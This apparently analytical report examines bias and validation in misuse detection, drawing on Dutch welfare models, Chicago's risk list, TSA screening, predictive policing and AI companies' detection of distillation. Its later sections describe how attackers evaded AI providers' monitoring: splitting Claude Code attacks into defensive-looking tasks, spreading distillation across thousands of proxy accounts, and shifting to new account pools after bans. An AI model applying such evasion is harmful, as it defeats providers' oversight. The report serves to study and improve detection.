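Amnesty International asked the Dutch government to ban nationality, ethnicity and their proxies from risk scores in the search for suspects. Nationality is easy to delete from a model, but proxies are much harder to find because several weak ones can combine into a strong one. Suppose a tenth of users belong to some group, and members are three times as likely as others to show each of three harmless habits. If the habits are otherwise unrelated, a user who shows all three has a 75% chance of belonging to the group. A designer who checked each habit separately might not have objected to any of them.

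The Dutch agency that pays student grants did not include nationality in the risk profile it used to find students who falsely claimed to live away from home. It selected students for checks by their type of education, their age and how close they lived to their parents. These criteria look sensible for that purpose, but they led inspectors disproportionately to students with a migration background. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls the system discriminatory.

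#### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by estimated risk of fraud or error. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, and described their tests in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model's 315 inputs did not include ethnicity, but they did include a person's neighbourhood and command of Dutch, along with age, sex, family circumstances and caseworkers' impressions. For some fields, the model used only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

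The journalists changed one characteristic at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise the score. Rotterdam's court of audit had warned in 2021 that inputs such as language could lead to biased results, and the city stopped using the model that year.

A city or an AI company can't simply delete every proxy for origin, because some proxies also carry other relevant information. Someone who reads Dutch badly may well make more mistakes on a welfare form, so language skill can help predict errors, though it is very weak evidence of dishonesty. A city that wanted fewer mistakes could have used poor Dutch as a reason to offer help with the form, which would have been hard to object to.

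Rotterdam's training data, a set of 12,707 earlier investigations, raised another difficulty. If investigators had looked harder at some groups, they would have found more errors there, and the model would have learned to direct investigators back to those groups. An AI company runs the same risk if it trains a detector on accounts its staff have banned.

#### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city developed Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The model used only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of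 model whose workings staff could inspect, and it consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, many of whom opposed the project.

The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a foreign nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less, and the gap shrank in tests.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications with problems, and the city abandoned it.

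With so few applications, chance may explain some of the reversal. The people who applied in 2023 may also have differed from those in the older investigations, so a correction that suited one group did not suit the other. Either way, a fairness test on old data could not replace a trial. The city could discover the reversal only because it had data on nationality and sex for testing, though the model never used them. A company that deletes such data may be unable to tell when its remaining inputs stand in for those traits.

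None of the 15 inputs to Amsterdam's model directly recorded deception, so its failure does not show that a fair model is impossible. AI companies looking for malware requests or coordinated copying have evidence much closer to the misuse, so they have less need for inputs that might act as proxies for origin.

### What the law forbids and whom it binds

The main European and American rules that bear on using origin or demographic traits in misuse detection differ in what they forbid and in whether they apply to private companies.

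| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Suppliers and users of such systems in the EU, with limits for private companies |
| Court of Justice, case C-817/19 | Passenger screening by race, religion and similar traits, or by neutral criteria that particularly disadvantage people with those traits | Authorities in EU countries that screen air passengers |
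| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 9 | Processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and certain other traits, unless an exception applies | Most organisations that handle such data, including foreign companies serving people in the EU |
| 42 U.S.C. 1981 | Intentional racial discrimination in contracts and, according to some courts, discrimination against non-citizens | Private companies and state authorities in the United States |
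| California's Unruh Act | Intentional discrimination by race, national origin, citizenship, primary language, immigration status and other traits | Businesses serving people in California |

#### European rules

The ban in the AI Act has applied since February 2025. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't by themselves justify a prediction of crime. The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The exemption would seem to cover software that helps a reviewer analyse an account that has repeatedly asked for working ransomware, but not a score that predicts who is likely to be a hacker from nationality and age alone.

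It is less clear when the ban applies to an AI company. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban can cover private companies that perform law-enforcement tasks or are legally required to assess the risk of crime, but not companies that profile customers to protect their own business, if predicting crime is only incidental. OpenAI screens conversations partly to protect its service, but it also looks for planned violence and refers some users to the police, which is hard to call incidental. The guidelines don't bind courts, so the question remains unsettled. Much misuse, such as copying a model in breach of the terms of service, may not be a crime.

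In C-817/19, the air-passenger case, the Court of Justice also limited the criteria that police may use. The criteria must point to people whom police could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, and they must include circumstances that count in a person's favour. The Court also ruled out self-learning software that changes the criteria without human review. The ruling does not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, but they could easily adopt the requirement to count favourable evidence. For instance, a virology question could count for less if the account had a long history of ordinary laboratory work.

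The GDPR's list of special categories includes ethnic origin but not nationality. A company's use of nationality data can still be unlawful. In the childcare case, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not treat the nationality data in the organised-fraud searches as data on ethnic origin, partly because staff had not combined them with details such as country of birth. It nevertheless found the use of the data unlawful because it was unnecessary and discriminatory.

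In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in a Lithuanian case that data can belong to a special category under the GDPR if someone can infer a sensitive fact from them, as a spouse's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. A time zone alone probably reveals too little about ethnic origin to qualify, but it is unsettled whether a time zone, a language and a surname together reveal enough. If they do, an AI company that combines them would need one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions, which do not include its ordinary business interest in preventing misuse.

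#### American rules

An accurate statistic is not a general defence to discrimination in American law. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, writes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let group averages justify otherwise illegal treatment of individuals, but finds such practices remain common. In 1978, the Court held that Los Angeles could not make female employees pay more into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average.

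Section 1981 gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens, and a paid subscription to a chatbot is a contract. The statute covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics but not on national origin as such, though these are difficult to separate in practice. Courts have disagreed about whether it bars private companies from discriminating against non-citizens. A federal appeals court in New York held in 1998 that it does, while one in New Orleans had held in 1987, before Congress amended the statute, that it does not. The statute probably would not protect a user in Shanghai.

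California's rule is the more direct constraint, because the Unruh Act names both citizenship and primary language. The act applies to online businesses, and the state's supreme court decided in 2019 that someone who visits a website intending to use it can sue over terms that exclude them, even without signing up. In 2018, a California appeals court let a case proceed against the dating app Tinder over its higher prices for users over 30. The court reasoned that even if older users had more money on average, some individuals would not. The same reasoning could apply to a company that restricts users because their group has a higher rate of misuse.

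It is unclear whether an extra review that the user never notices denies her "full and equal" service, though a ban or a weaker model more plausibly would. The Act generally requires intentional discrimination, so using language as an input may be lawful if it disadvantages immigrants only by accident. A company that chose time zone as an input because it tracks nationality would find it harder to argue that the disadvantage was accidental.

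In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models, a distinction the Unruh Act generally forbids. A valid federal order would override the state law, but this order's validity was disputed.

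## Learning from risk lists in policing and behaviour spotting in airports

Flags based on evidence about individuals instead of nationality can still work badly, and two American security programmes failed for different reasons. Chicago's police scored people mainly on their arrest records and associates. The scores gave some indication of who was in danger, but police had no effective way to use them and sometimes treated a high score as grounds for suspicion. Airport officers were told to ignore who passengers were and watch how they behaved, but the behaviour was almost useless for finding dangerous people.

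### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

From 2012, the Chicago Police Department used a series of statistical models to predict who would be involved in a shooting. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for RAND, a research organisation. That version had only two inputs. The first was the number of homicide victims who had previously been arrested with the person. The second was the number of other victims who had been arrested with one of the person's fellow arrestees. Recent links counted for more. The score was meant to use these links to past victims to predict who would be killed next.

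In March 2013, the department put 426 people on the list and told district commanders to act on it, with almost no guidance on how. Most commanders told their officers to contact the people listed, either at home or when officers happened to notice them. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, to warn him not to commit further crimes.

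Choosing at random who went on the list would have allowed the cleanest test, but the department refused. Its staff had adjusted the model's selection by hand, leaving some people with high scores off the list. Saunders and colleagues used these people to build a comparison group, weighting it to resemble the listed people in age, arrests, earlier police contact and risk score. They followed both groups for a year.

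Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. They were about 50% more likely to have a recorded encounter with police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest figure is imprecise because it rests on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group. The police attributed it to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting, which would mean they were using a list of likely victims to find suspects.

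Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but this was probably part of an existing trend. The evaluators found a similar drop when they analysed the data as if the list had started in any of the six months before.

The model did find people at unusual risk. Three of the 426 died by homicide within a year, a rate more than 200 times that of residents without a criminal record. However, the rate was only about twice that of unlisted people who also had an arrest link to a homicide victim, and three deaths are too few to be sure of even that difference. Those three were also a small fraction of the city's 405 homicide victims that year. The Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the models, later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a far better prediction, though of a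 broader outcome. It doesn't show that the police could prevent any of the violence.

#### What the inspector general found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two versions of the model. By version 5, the inputs included age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and the number of times someone had been the victim of a shooting or assault. Everyone police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, and by July 2018 this covered 399,412 people. The model was meant to identify future shooting victims, among others, but someone who had survived a shooting and had no arrests was not scored, while someone with a single arrest for speeding could be.

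An arrest counted towards a person's score even if a court later acquitted them. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they went out of date.

Every officer could see the scores, and many misunderstood them. About 16% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander said about 95% were members or associates. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office did, and prosecutors sometimes received scores. People who got a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if they were later arrested.

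When RAND published its results on version 1, the department replied that it was already using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, and the department ended the programme in November 2019.

### Spotting stress at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at American airports, flagged passengers by their behaviour. In its programme SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), officers watched queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, usually spending less than 30 seconds on each passenger. Each sign was worth a number of points. Officers searched any passenger who reached a threshold, and tried to start a casual conversation during the search. They called in the police if the passenger scored more points or if they found something such as a forged document.

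The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little reason to think that behaviour spotting in airports worked. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), the TSA had spent about $900 million on its SPOT programme since 2007 and had about 3,000 officers working on it at 176 airports. GAO reviewed four analyses covering a total of more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who relied on behavioural signs were right 54% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

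If observers are equally good at judging liars and honest people, 54% accuracy means they are only 1.17 times as likely to judge a liar deceptive as an honest person. If one passenger in 100,000 is a threat, a flag with the same ratio would raise the odds that a flagged passenger is a threat to about one in 85,000.

Officers at 49 airports picked out about 61,000 passengers for extra screening over two years. They referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those picked out. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, forged documents and outstanding warrants. TSA officials rarely heard how later investigations ended, so they couldn't say whether the programme had ever found a terrorist.

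#### The study that seemed to support SPOT

A 2011 validation study funded by the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. High-risk passengers were those who had a forged document or a serious prohibited item, or whom police arrested.

GAO showed why the comparison was unreliable. Officers knew which passengers came from the random sample and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers selected by SPOT also started the second stage with enough points to pass the first threshold, while randomly selected passengers started at or near zero. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so SPOT's passengers were more likely to meet the police, who alone could arrest them. The sample also wasn't always random. At one airport,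 officers called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger in that position.

GAO also reanalysed the study's data on 41 signs. Eighteen were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, but 20 were more common among low-risk passengers on at least one. Both results are uncertain because GAO considered the underlying records unreliable.

The department objected that most research on lie detection was not done in airports and that GAO had ignored unpublished studies. GAO answered that it had read the studies the department supplied, and that the published research included high-stakes settings such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The department also argued that SPOT looked for fear and stress rather than lies. This argument doesn't help much, because people who are afraid of flying or late for a connection also show fear and stress, and an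 attacker may show neither. In the terms used earlier for sorting inputs, looking nervous is conduct, but it isn't part of the misuse.

When the behaviour to be flagged is vaguely defined, officers can also end up selecting people by their traits. GAO described a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, where passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to face further questions. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others of similar physical appearance. They concluded that the original result was due more to profiling than to watching behaviour. In the United States, 5 of 25 SPOT officers interviewed said that profiling happened at their airports. GAO could not check whether it did, partly because the programme's database had no field for race.

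The TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs, including the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and cited 178 sources in support. In a follow-up report, *Aviation Security* (2017), GAO accepted only three of the sources as valid evidence, and these supported eight of the signs. Most of the other sources were news articles, opinion pieces, screenshots of medical websites and the like. The TSA began training screeners on the revised list the following month, according to HSToday.

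### What validating a signal requires

Behavioural signals need testing as much as personal traits do. An AI company might suspect users who rephrase a request after the model refuses it, much as TSA officers suspected passengers who fidgeted. Rephrasing could plausibly indicate misuse, but people also rephrase to clear up a misunderstanding.

The company first has to define the outcome it wants the signal to predict. "Suspicious user" is too vague, but a reviewer can look for "a user who tried to get working malware to use against someone else's computer". Chicago's models put shooting victims and shooters under one outcome, "party to violence", although the two need very different responses.

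The data on that outcome must be independent of the tool under test. Chicago's extra arrests are weak evidence because officers may have used the list to look for suspects. In a company's test, reviewers shouldn't see the score, the signal or any trait.

Finally, the company needs a comparison group. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 users who rephrased a refused request and find that 30 were seeking malware. If they find only three such users among 1,000 who were refused and did not rephrase, rephrasing is a useful signal. If they find 25, the signal is close to worthless, and the difference could easily be chance. The 30 cases would look like a success either way, just as the 365 arrests did. Both groups must also get equally thorough reviews, which the randomly selected passengers in the SPOT comparison did not get.

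A company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the detector or the model it protects. Otherwise its evaluation may cover an outdated version, as happened in Chicago, which had an evaluation of version 1 but was using version 5.

### How scrutiny can produce its own evidence

Even a tested signal can become misleading if the company keeps updating it with cases that the signal helped to find. Suppose two groups of users, A and B, are the same size and equally likely to commit misuse. The company has 60 recorded cases from A and 40 from B, only because its reviewers used to examine more of A's accounts. It can review 100 accounts a month, and reviewers find misuse in one in ten of the accounts they review from either group.

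| How the company assigns reviews | Recorded cases after ten months | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 110 in A, 90 in B | 55% |
| In proportion to recorded cases | 120 in A, 80 in B | 60% |
| All to the group with more recorded cases | 160 in A, 40 in B | 80% |

Under proportional assignment, the original error never shrinks, and each month's figures seem to confirm it. If the company sends all reviews to the group with more cases, the error grows. The company could detect the error by dividing each group's cases by its reviews, which gives 10% for both, but only if it still reviews some accounts in each group.

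Lum and Isaac looked for such a loop in Oakland, California. Police there recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Lum and Isaac fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. Police following its predictions would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. They then simulated police finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the predictions concentrated more and more on the places already targeted.

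Predictive policing can also exaggerate a small real difference between areas. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a single officer who chooses between two areas based on past discoveries of crime. If a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, a fair split of visits would be about 48 to 52, but the officer in the model eventually goes only to the second area. Ensign and colleagues expect similar trouble with tools that predict reoffending, such as COMPAS, because courts learn the outcome only for prisoners they release.

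#### Replies to the feedback argument

PredPol answered that it left drug crime out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights data group behind the Oakland study, Lum replied that the study's argument holds for any records that cover some neighbourhoods better than others, including crimes reported by the public.

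The best evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on three police divisions where officers received a daily patrol map drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The predictions covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts' maps.

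This shows that the algorithm did not make arrests noticeably more biased than human analysts did, but both could have been biased. Brantingham and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for systems that use arrests or personal information, such as Chicago's list. Reports from victims help because they arrive whether or not police are watching. In Ensign and colleagues' model, these reports weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it.

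*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that bias from this feedback loop usually grew, but could subside for a time and then return when the pattern of reported crime changed. A company that checked for bias only once, while it had subsided, might therefore miss it.

### How watching one group can increase misuse elsewhere

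Bernard Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* argues that focusing checks on one group can increase total offending, even when the records are accurate. If checks deter people, moving checks to one group reduces deterrence in the others. Total offending can therefore rise if the group under closer watch responds weakly to checks and everyone else responds strongly.

Suppose 10,000 people belong to a profiled group and 90,000 do not. Police can make 10,000 checks. They first spread them evenly across all 100,000 people, then double the number for the profiled group. Offending in that group falls by 4%. Everyone else now faces 11% fewer checks, and their offending rises by 5%.

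| | Even checks | Extra checks on the profiled group |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the profiled group | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Checks on everyone else | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Offenders in the profiled group | 500 | 480 |
| Offenders elsewhere | 900 | 945 |
| **All offenders** | **1,400** | **1,425** |
| Offenders caught | 140 | 180 |

Profiling looks like a success in police records because the police catch 40 more offenders, but the number of offenders has risen by 25. Shalizi, a statistician, points this out in his review of the book. He adds that group size matters, since a small change in a large majority can outweigh a larger change in a minority.

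The result depends on how strongly each group is assumed to respond to profiling. If offending in the profiled group had fallen by 20% instead of 4%, the total would have dropped to 1,345. Moskos, another reviewer, finds the argument more intriguing as theory than as practice and thinks it relies too heavily on people weighing the consequences of crime rationally. Police who knew how each group responds could put their checks where they deter most, so a defender of profiling can say that Harcourt has only shown how to do it badly. But police seldom know those responses and can't infer them from a higher catch rate. The argument is therefore a good reason not to judge profiling by its catch rate, though it can't show that a particular profile increases crime.

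### What carries over to AI services

An AI company can avoid feedback loops more easily than the police can. Police find out about a crime only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, but a classifier that screens every prompt can detect a malware request from a group that reviewers have never examined.

The feedback loop can return if the company trains its next classifier on confirmed cases, because reviewers confirm misuse only in the accounts they open. To guard against this, the company can also review a random sample of all flagged accounts, compare the groups by confirmed cases per review, and give the random reviews enough weight in training.

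An AI company has more trouble learning true outcomes than Chicago's police did, since the police at least knew who had been shot. A company rarely learns whether a user ran the malware or whether the failing virus experiment was part of a weapons project. This is a much bigger problem for detecting planned violence than for detecting large-scale copying of a model, where the traffic is itself the misuse. Violence happens elsewhere, and the company may have only a reviewer's opinion to train on. When OpenAI refers a user to the police, it should ask what they found, though the police may not be able to say. Without that information, a count of referrals is no better a measure of accuracy than the TSA's count was.

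Harcourt's argument is weaker where software screens everyone, since extra attention to one group doesn't have to reduce attention to the rest. It still applies to human review and to any other check that the company can't run on every account. Deterrence also requires users to know or guess whom the company watches, and most have little idea. But secret rules can become public, as the time zone check in Claude Code did, and a misuser who learns of one can respond more easily than a driver trying to avoid a police stop.

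## Detecting conduct across conversations and accounts

A single prompt is often not enough to identify misuse, even when a company can see everything a user types. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of accounts, very probably in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. The group mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its victims. An immigrant writing to her landlord might ask for the same help. But the group also used OpenAI's models to make fake bar association membership cards, and a reviewer who has seen one of those cards has reason to suspect that the translations are part of a scam.

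Sometimes the requests that reveal misuse are spread across different sessions or accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the attack by combining evidence from separate sessions.

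### Scoring and summarising one account

The simplest way to use a series of requests is to keep a running score for each account. Under Bayes' rule, each new request multiplies the odds of misuse by its likelihood ratio. If the requests are independent, software can add up the logarithms of those ratios and raise a flag when the total passes a threshold:

score after n requests = log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

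Suppose questions about defeating antivirus software make up 30% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's, and there is one attacker for every 100,000 ordinary users. One such question has a likelihood ratio of 30, which raises the odds that the user is an attacker to only about 1 in 3,300. Each request about anything else has a ratio of about 0.7, which lowers the odds slightly. If six of an account's first twenty requests are about defeating antivirus software, the combined ratio is about 5.7 million, and the odds become 57 to 1 in favour of misuse.

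Those odds are much too high, because real requests aren't independent. Someone who develops antivirus software will ask about it all week. Her tenth question adds almost nothing to what the company learned from her first, yet the formula counts it in full. The formula would treat the vaccine researcher with the failing virus experiment the same way. A useful score has to give most weight to new kinds of evidence, such as a move from asking how a weakness works to asking for a tool that exploits it on a named company's server. A system that only adds points should also let old points expire, or anyone who uses the service long enough will cross the threshold.

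A summary can preserve context that a score leaves out. With Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, a reviewer can take in a month of activity in a few minutes. But a summary can also omit a detail that would have cleared someone, such as the fact that the server she was attacking was a practice machine she had built. Reviewers should therefore read the original conversations before they act.

Clio, another Anthropic system, uses a model to extract the subject of each conversation, leaving out personal details, and groups similar conversations from different users into clusters that staff can inspect. Anthropic built it largely to learn what people use Claude for, but a cluster of nearly identical requests from many accounts can also reveal a spam operation. Anthropic used Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers together in the investigations that uncovered the network of fake personas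 and the hiring fraud. In its account of those cases, Anthropic doesn't report how often the tools flagged innocent people.

### Methods from fraud detection

Card companies have long faced the same problem, since a thief and the cardholder may both use the card to buy petrol. One of their standard tools is the velocity check, which counts how often something happens within a set period. Five purchases in ten minutes on a card normally used once a day can lead to a block, even if each purchase is ordinary.

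American security agencies have advised AI companies to use similar checks. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, subscriptions with unusual levels of use, and usage volumes typical of a large business. These checks take few resources to run, but a start-up could trigger all three on the day it launches a product. They make more sense as a reason to look at the traffic than to ban the account.

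A fixed limit treats a pharmacist and a software firm alike, so fraud teams also compare customers with their own past. A common measure is how far today's activity lies from the usual level, divided by the usual day-to-day variation:

deviation = (today's requests − usual requests) ÷ usual variation

If the pharmacist normally sends 40 requests a day, give or take 10, then a day with 400 is above her normal level by 36 times her usual variation. A software firm that normally sends 5,000, give or take 1,000, could send the same 360 extra requests without anyone noticing.

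A sudden change in how an account is used often means that somebody else has got into it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August of that year, describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use an AI model. They used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Comparing this activity with the company's normal traffic might have exposed the theft sooner. Because the company was a victim, the sensible response to such a flag is to warn the customer and replace the key. This comparison doesn't work for new accounts, which have no history, and it will sometimes flag legitimate changes, such as a pharmacist starting to learn programming.

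#### Linking accounts

Fraud teams also look for accounts that share a device, a card, an address or a phone number. The strength of a link depends on how many unrelated people could share the same detail. Two accounts that use the same card are almost certainly connected, though the users may be a married couple, while accounts on the same university network could belong to any of thousands of strangers.

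Errors build up when a company follows links from one account to the next. If each link is 95% reliable and errors are independent, there is only a 60% chance that every link in a chain of ten is right. Before banning an account for its connection to a proven offender, a company should have evidence of a strong, direct link or some evidence from the account's own activity.

Users' complaints about OpenAI in November 2026 suggest how linking accounts might go wrong. Around 2 November, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Six days later, many people reported that they had lost their accounts. Resellers and people who shared subscriptions were prominent among them, but so were verified students and customers in countries with low prices, such as Turkey and Egypt. Some said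 they had only used their own account.

OpenAI had not commented on the bans when the article appeared, so any connection with the new limits was speculation. Banned resellers have a reason to claim innocence. Even so, a family sharing one computer can reach a device limit as easily as a small reseller.

### When banks drop whole categories of customer

Banks have also dealt with risk much more crudely through de-risking, which means dropping a whole category of customers instead of examining each one. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle an American money-laundering case. After that, other banks had a strong reason to drop customers who brought in small fees but might expose them to enormous fines.

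In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of most of the money-transfer firms it served in Britain because it was concerned that some firms in the business lacked proper checks against crime. The firms it tried to drop included Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, which had hardly any working banks. By common estimates, Somalis abroad were sending home more than a billion dollars a year, and many families needed the money for food and school fees. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order that kept its account open, and the two companies settled the following year.

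De-risking also hurt charities. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks, often delayed transfers. In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury listed charities and smaller money-transfer firms among the customers most affected. It also warned that de-risking pushes payments out of the regulated system, so investigators can no longer see them.

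The banks' best defence was that checking a small money-transfer firm properly could cost more than the firm paid in fees, in which case the bank lost money by keeping it as a customer. An AI company has less of an excuse, because its software already screens every customer's prompts and judging a user in Mogadishu by her conduct adds almost no cost.

Excluding a category of users can also strengthen the misuse it was meant to prevent. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market in resold access that grew because American AI companies don't serve China. Its customers include students, professors and programmers. Resellers record these customers' prompts and the model's responses, and some sell the records to Chinese companies that train their own models on them. The regional bans may have other justifications, but here they have sent honest users to resellers,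 some of whom supply distillers.

### The distillation campaigns

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 are a good test of how well a company can detect misuse from conduct alone. According to Anthropic, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The exchanges were spread over about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 700 each. A busy programmer could reach 700 in a few weeks, so a velocity check on individual accounts would have had trouble distinguishing these accounts from those of legitimate customers.

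The evidence about conduct came from the traffic as a whole. The prompts arrived tens of thousands of times in slightly different versions and concentrated on a few abilities that are especially valuable to copy, such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in identical, synchronized patterns. They asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric, and both tasks produce training data. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

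Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An insurer that sorts claims may send the same prompt all day with different details, a university may grade thousands of essays against one marking scheme, and many customers switch to a new model as soon as it comes out. But an insurer has no reason to divide its work among hundreds of accounts that appear to belong to strangers, so the signs together were much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

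#### Whether the flag needed the laboratories' names

Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to work out who was responsible. It compared network addresses and examined request metadata, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's public product plans.

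The flag did not depend on any of those names. A start-up in Ohio that sent the same traffic through the same kind of false accounts would have broken the same rule against copying, and Anthropic could have banned it on the same grounds. Anthropic did need evidence that the accounts were working together, because coordination was a large part of the case. A shared payment method can help show this without revealing anyone's employer or nationality. However, Anthropic did not explain in what order its staff found the evidence, so a suspicious network address may have first drawn their attention.

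OpenAI reported a similar mixture in a smaller case. It banned a few accounts whose users had looked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings, asked about face-swapping software and drafted deceptive emails. The users wrote in Chinese, worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI judged from these traits, which millions of honest people share, that the accounts probably came from China.

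One of those traits, writing prompts in simplified characters, did bear on the conduct. The emails were supposedly from employees of a Hong Kong company, but simplified characters are standard on the mainland and much less common in Hong Kong. They mattered here because they didn't fit the users' story, although many mainlanders work in Hong Kong. Using simplified characters is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

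After accounts are flagged, naming the laboratory behind them lets a company warn others and ask governments to act, and it can make enforcement more effective. Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them individually, so that it can act against the whole operation. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

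Attribution also introduces errors, and outsiders often can't check it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. OpenAI linked parts of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. If the link is wrong, OpenAI has accused the wrong company, but its reason for stopping the traffic is still valid.

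#### Other campaigns

Earlier in February, according to TechInformed, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of continuing to copy its models by new methods, and Google had described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and put Alibaba's total between May and July at more than 151 million exchanges.

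Four of these cases come with enough detail to work out how busy an average account was.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June (Uren) | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, June (Anthropic) | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Xiaomi, March and April (Anthropic) | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests (Anthropic) | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

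Some accounts were probably open for only part of the period and busier during that time. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or about 850 each. Still, an ordinary customer might well send six or even 26 exchanges a day. A limit strict enough to catch accounts with those averages would catch a huge number of honest users too.

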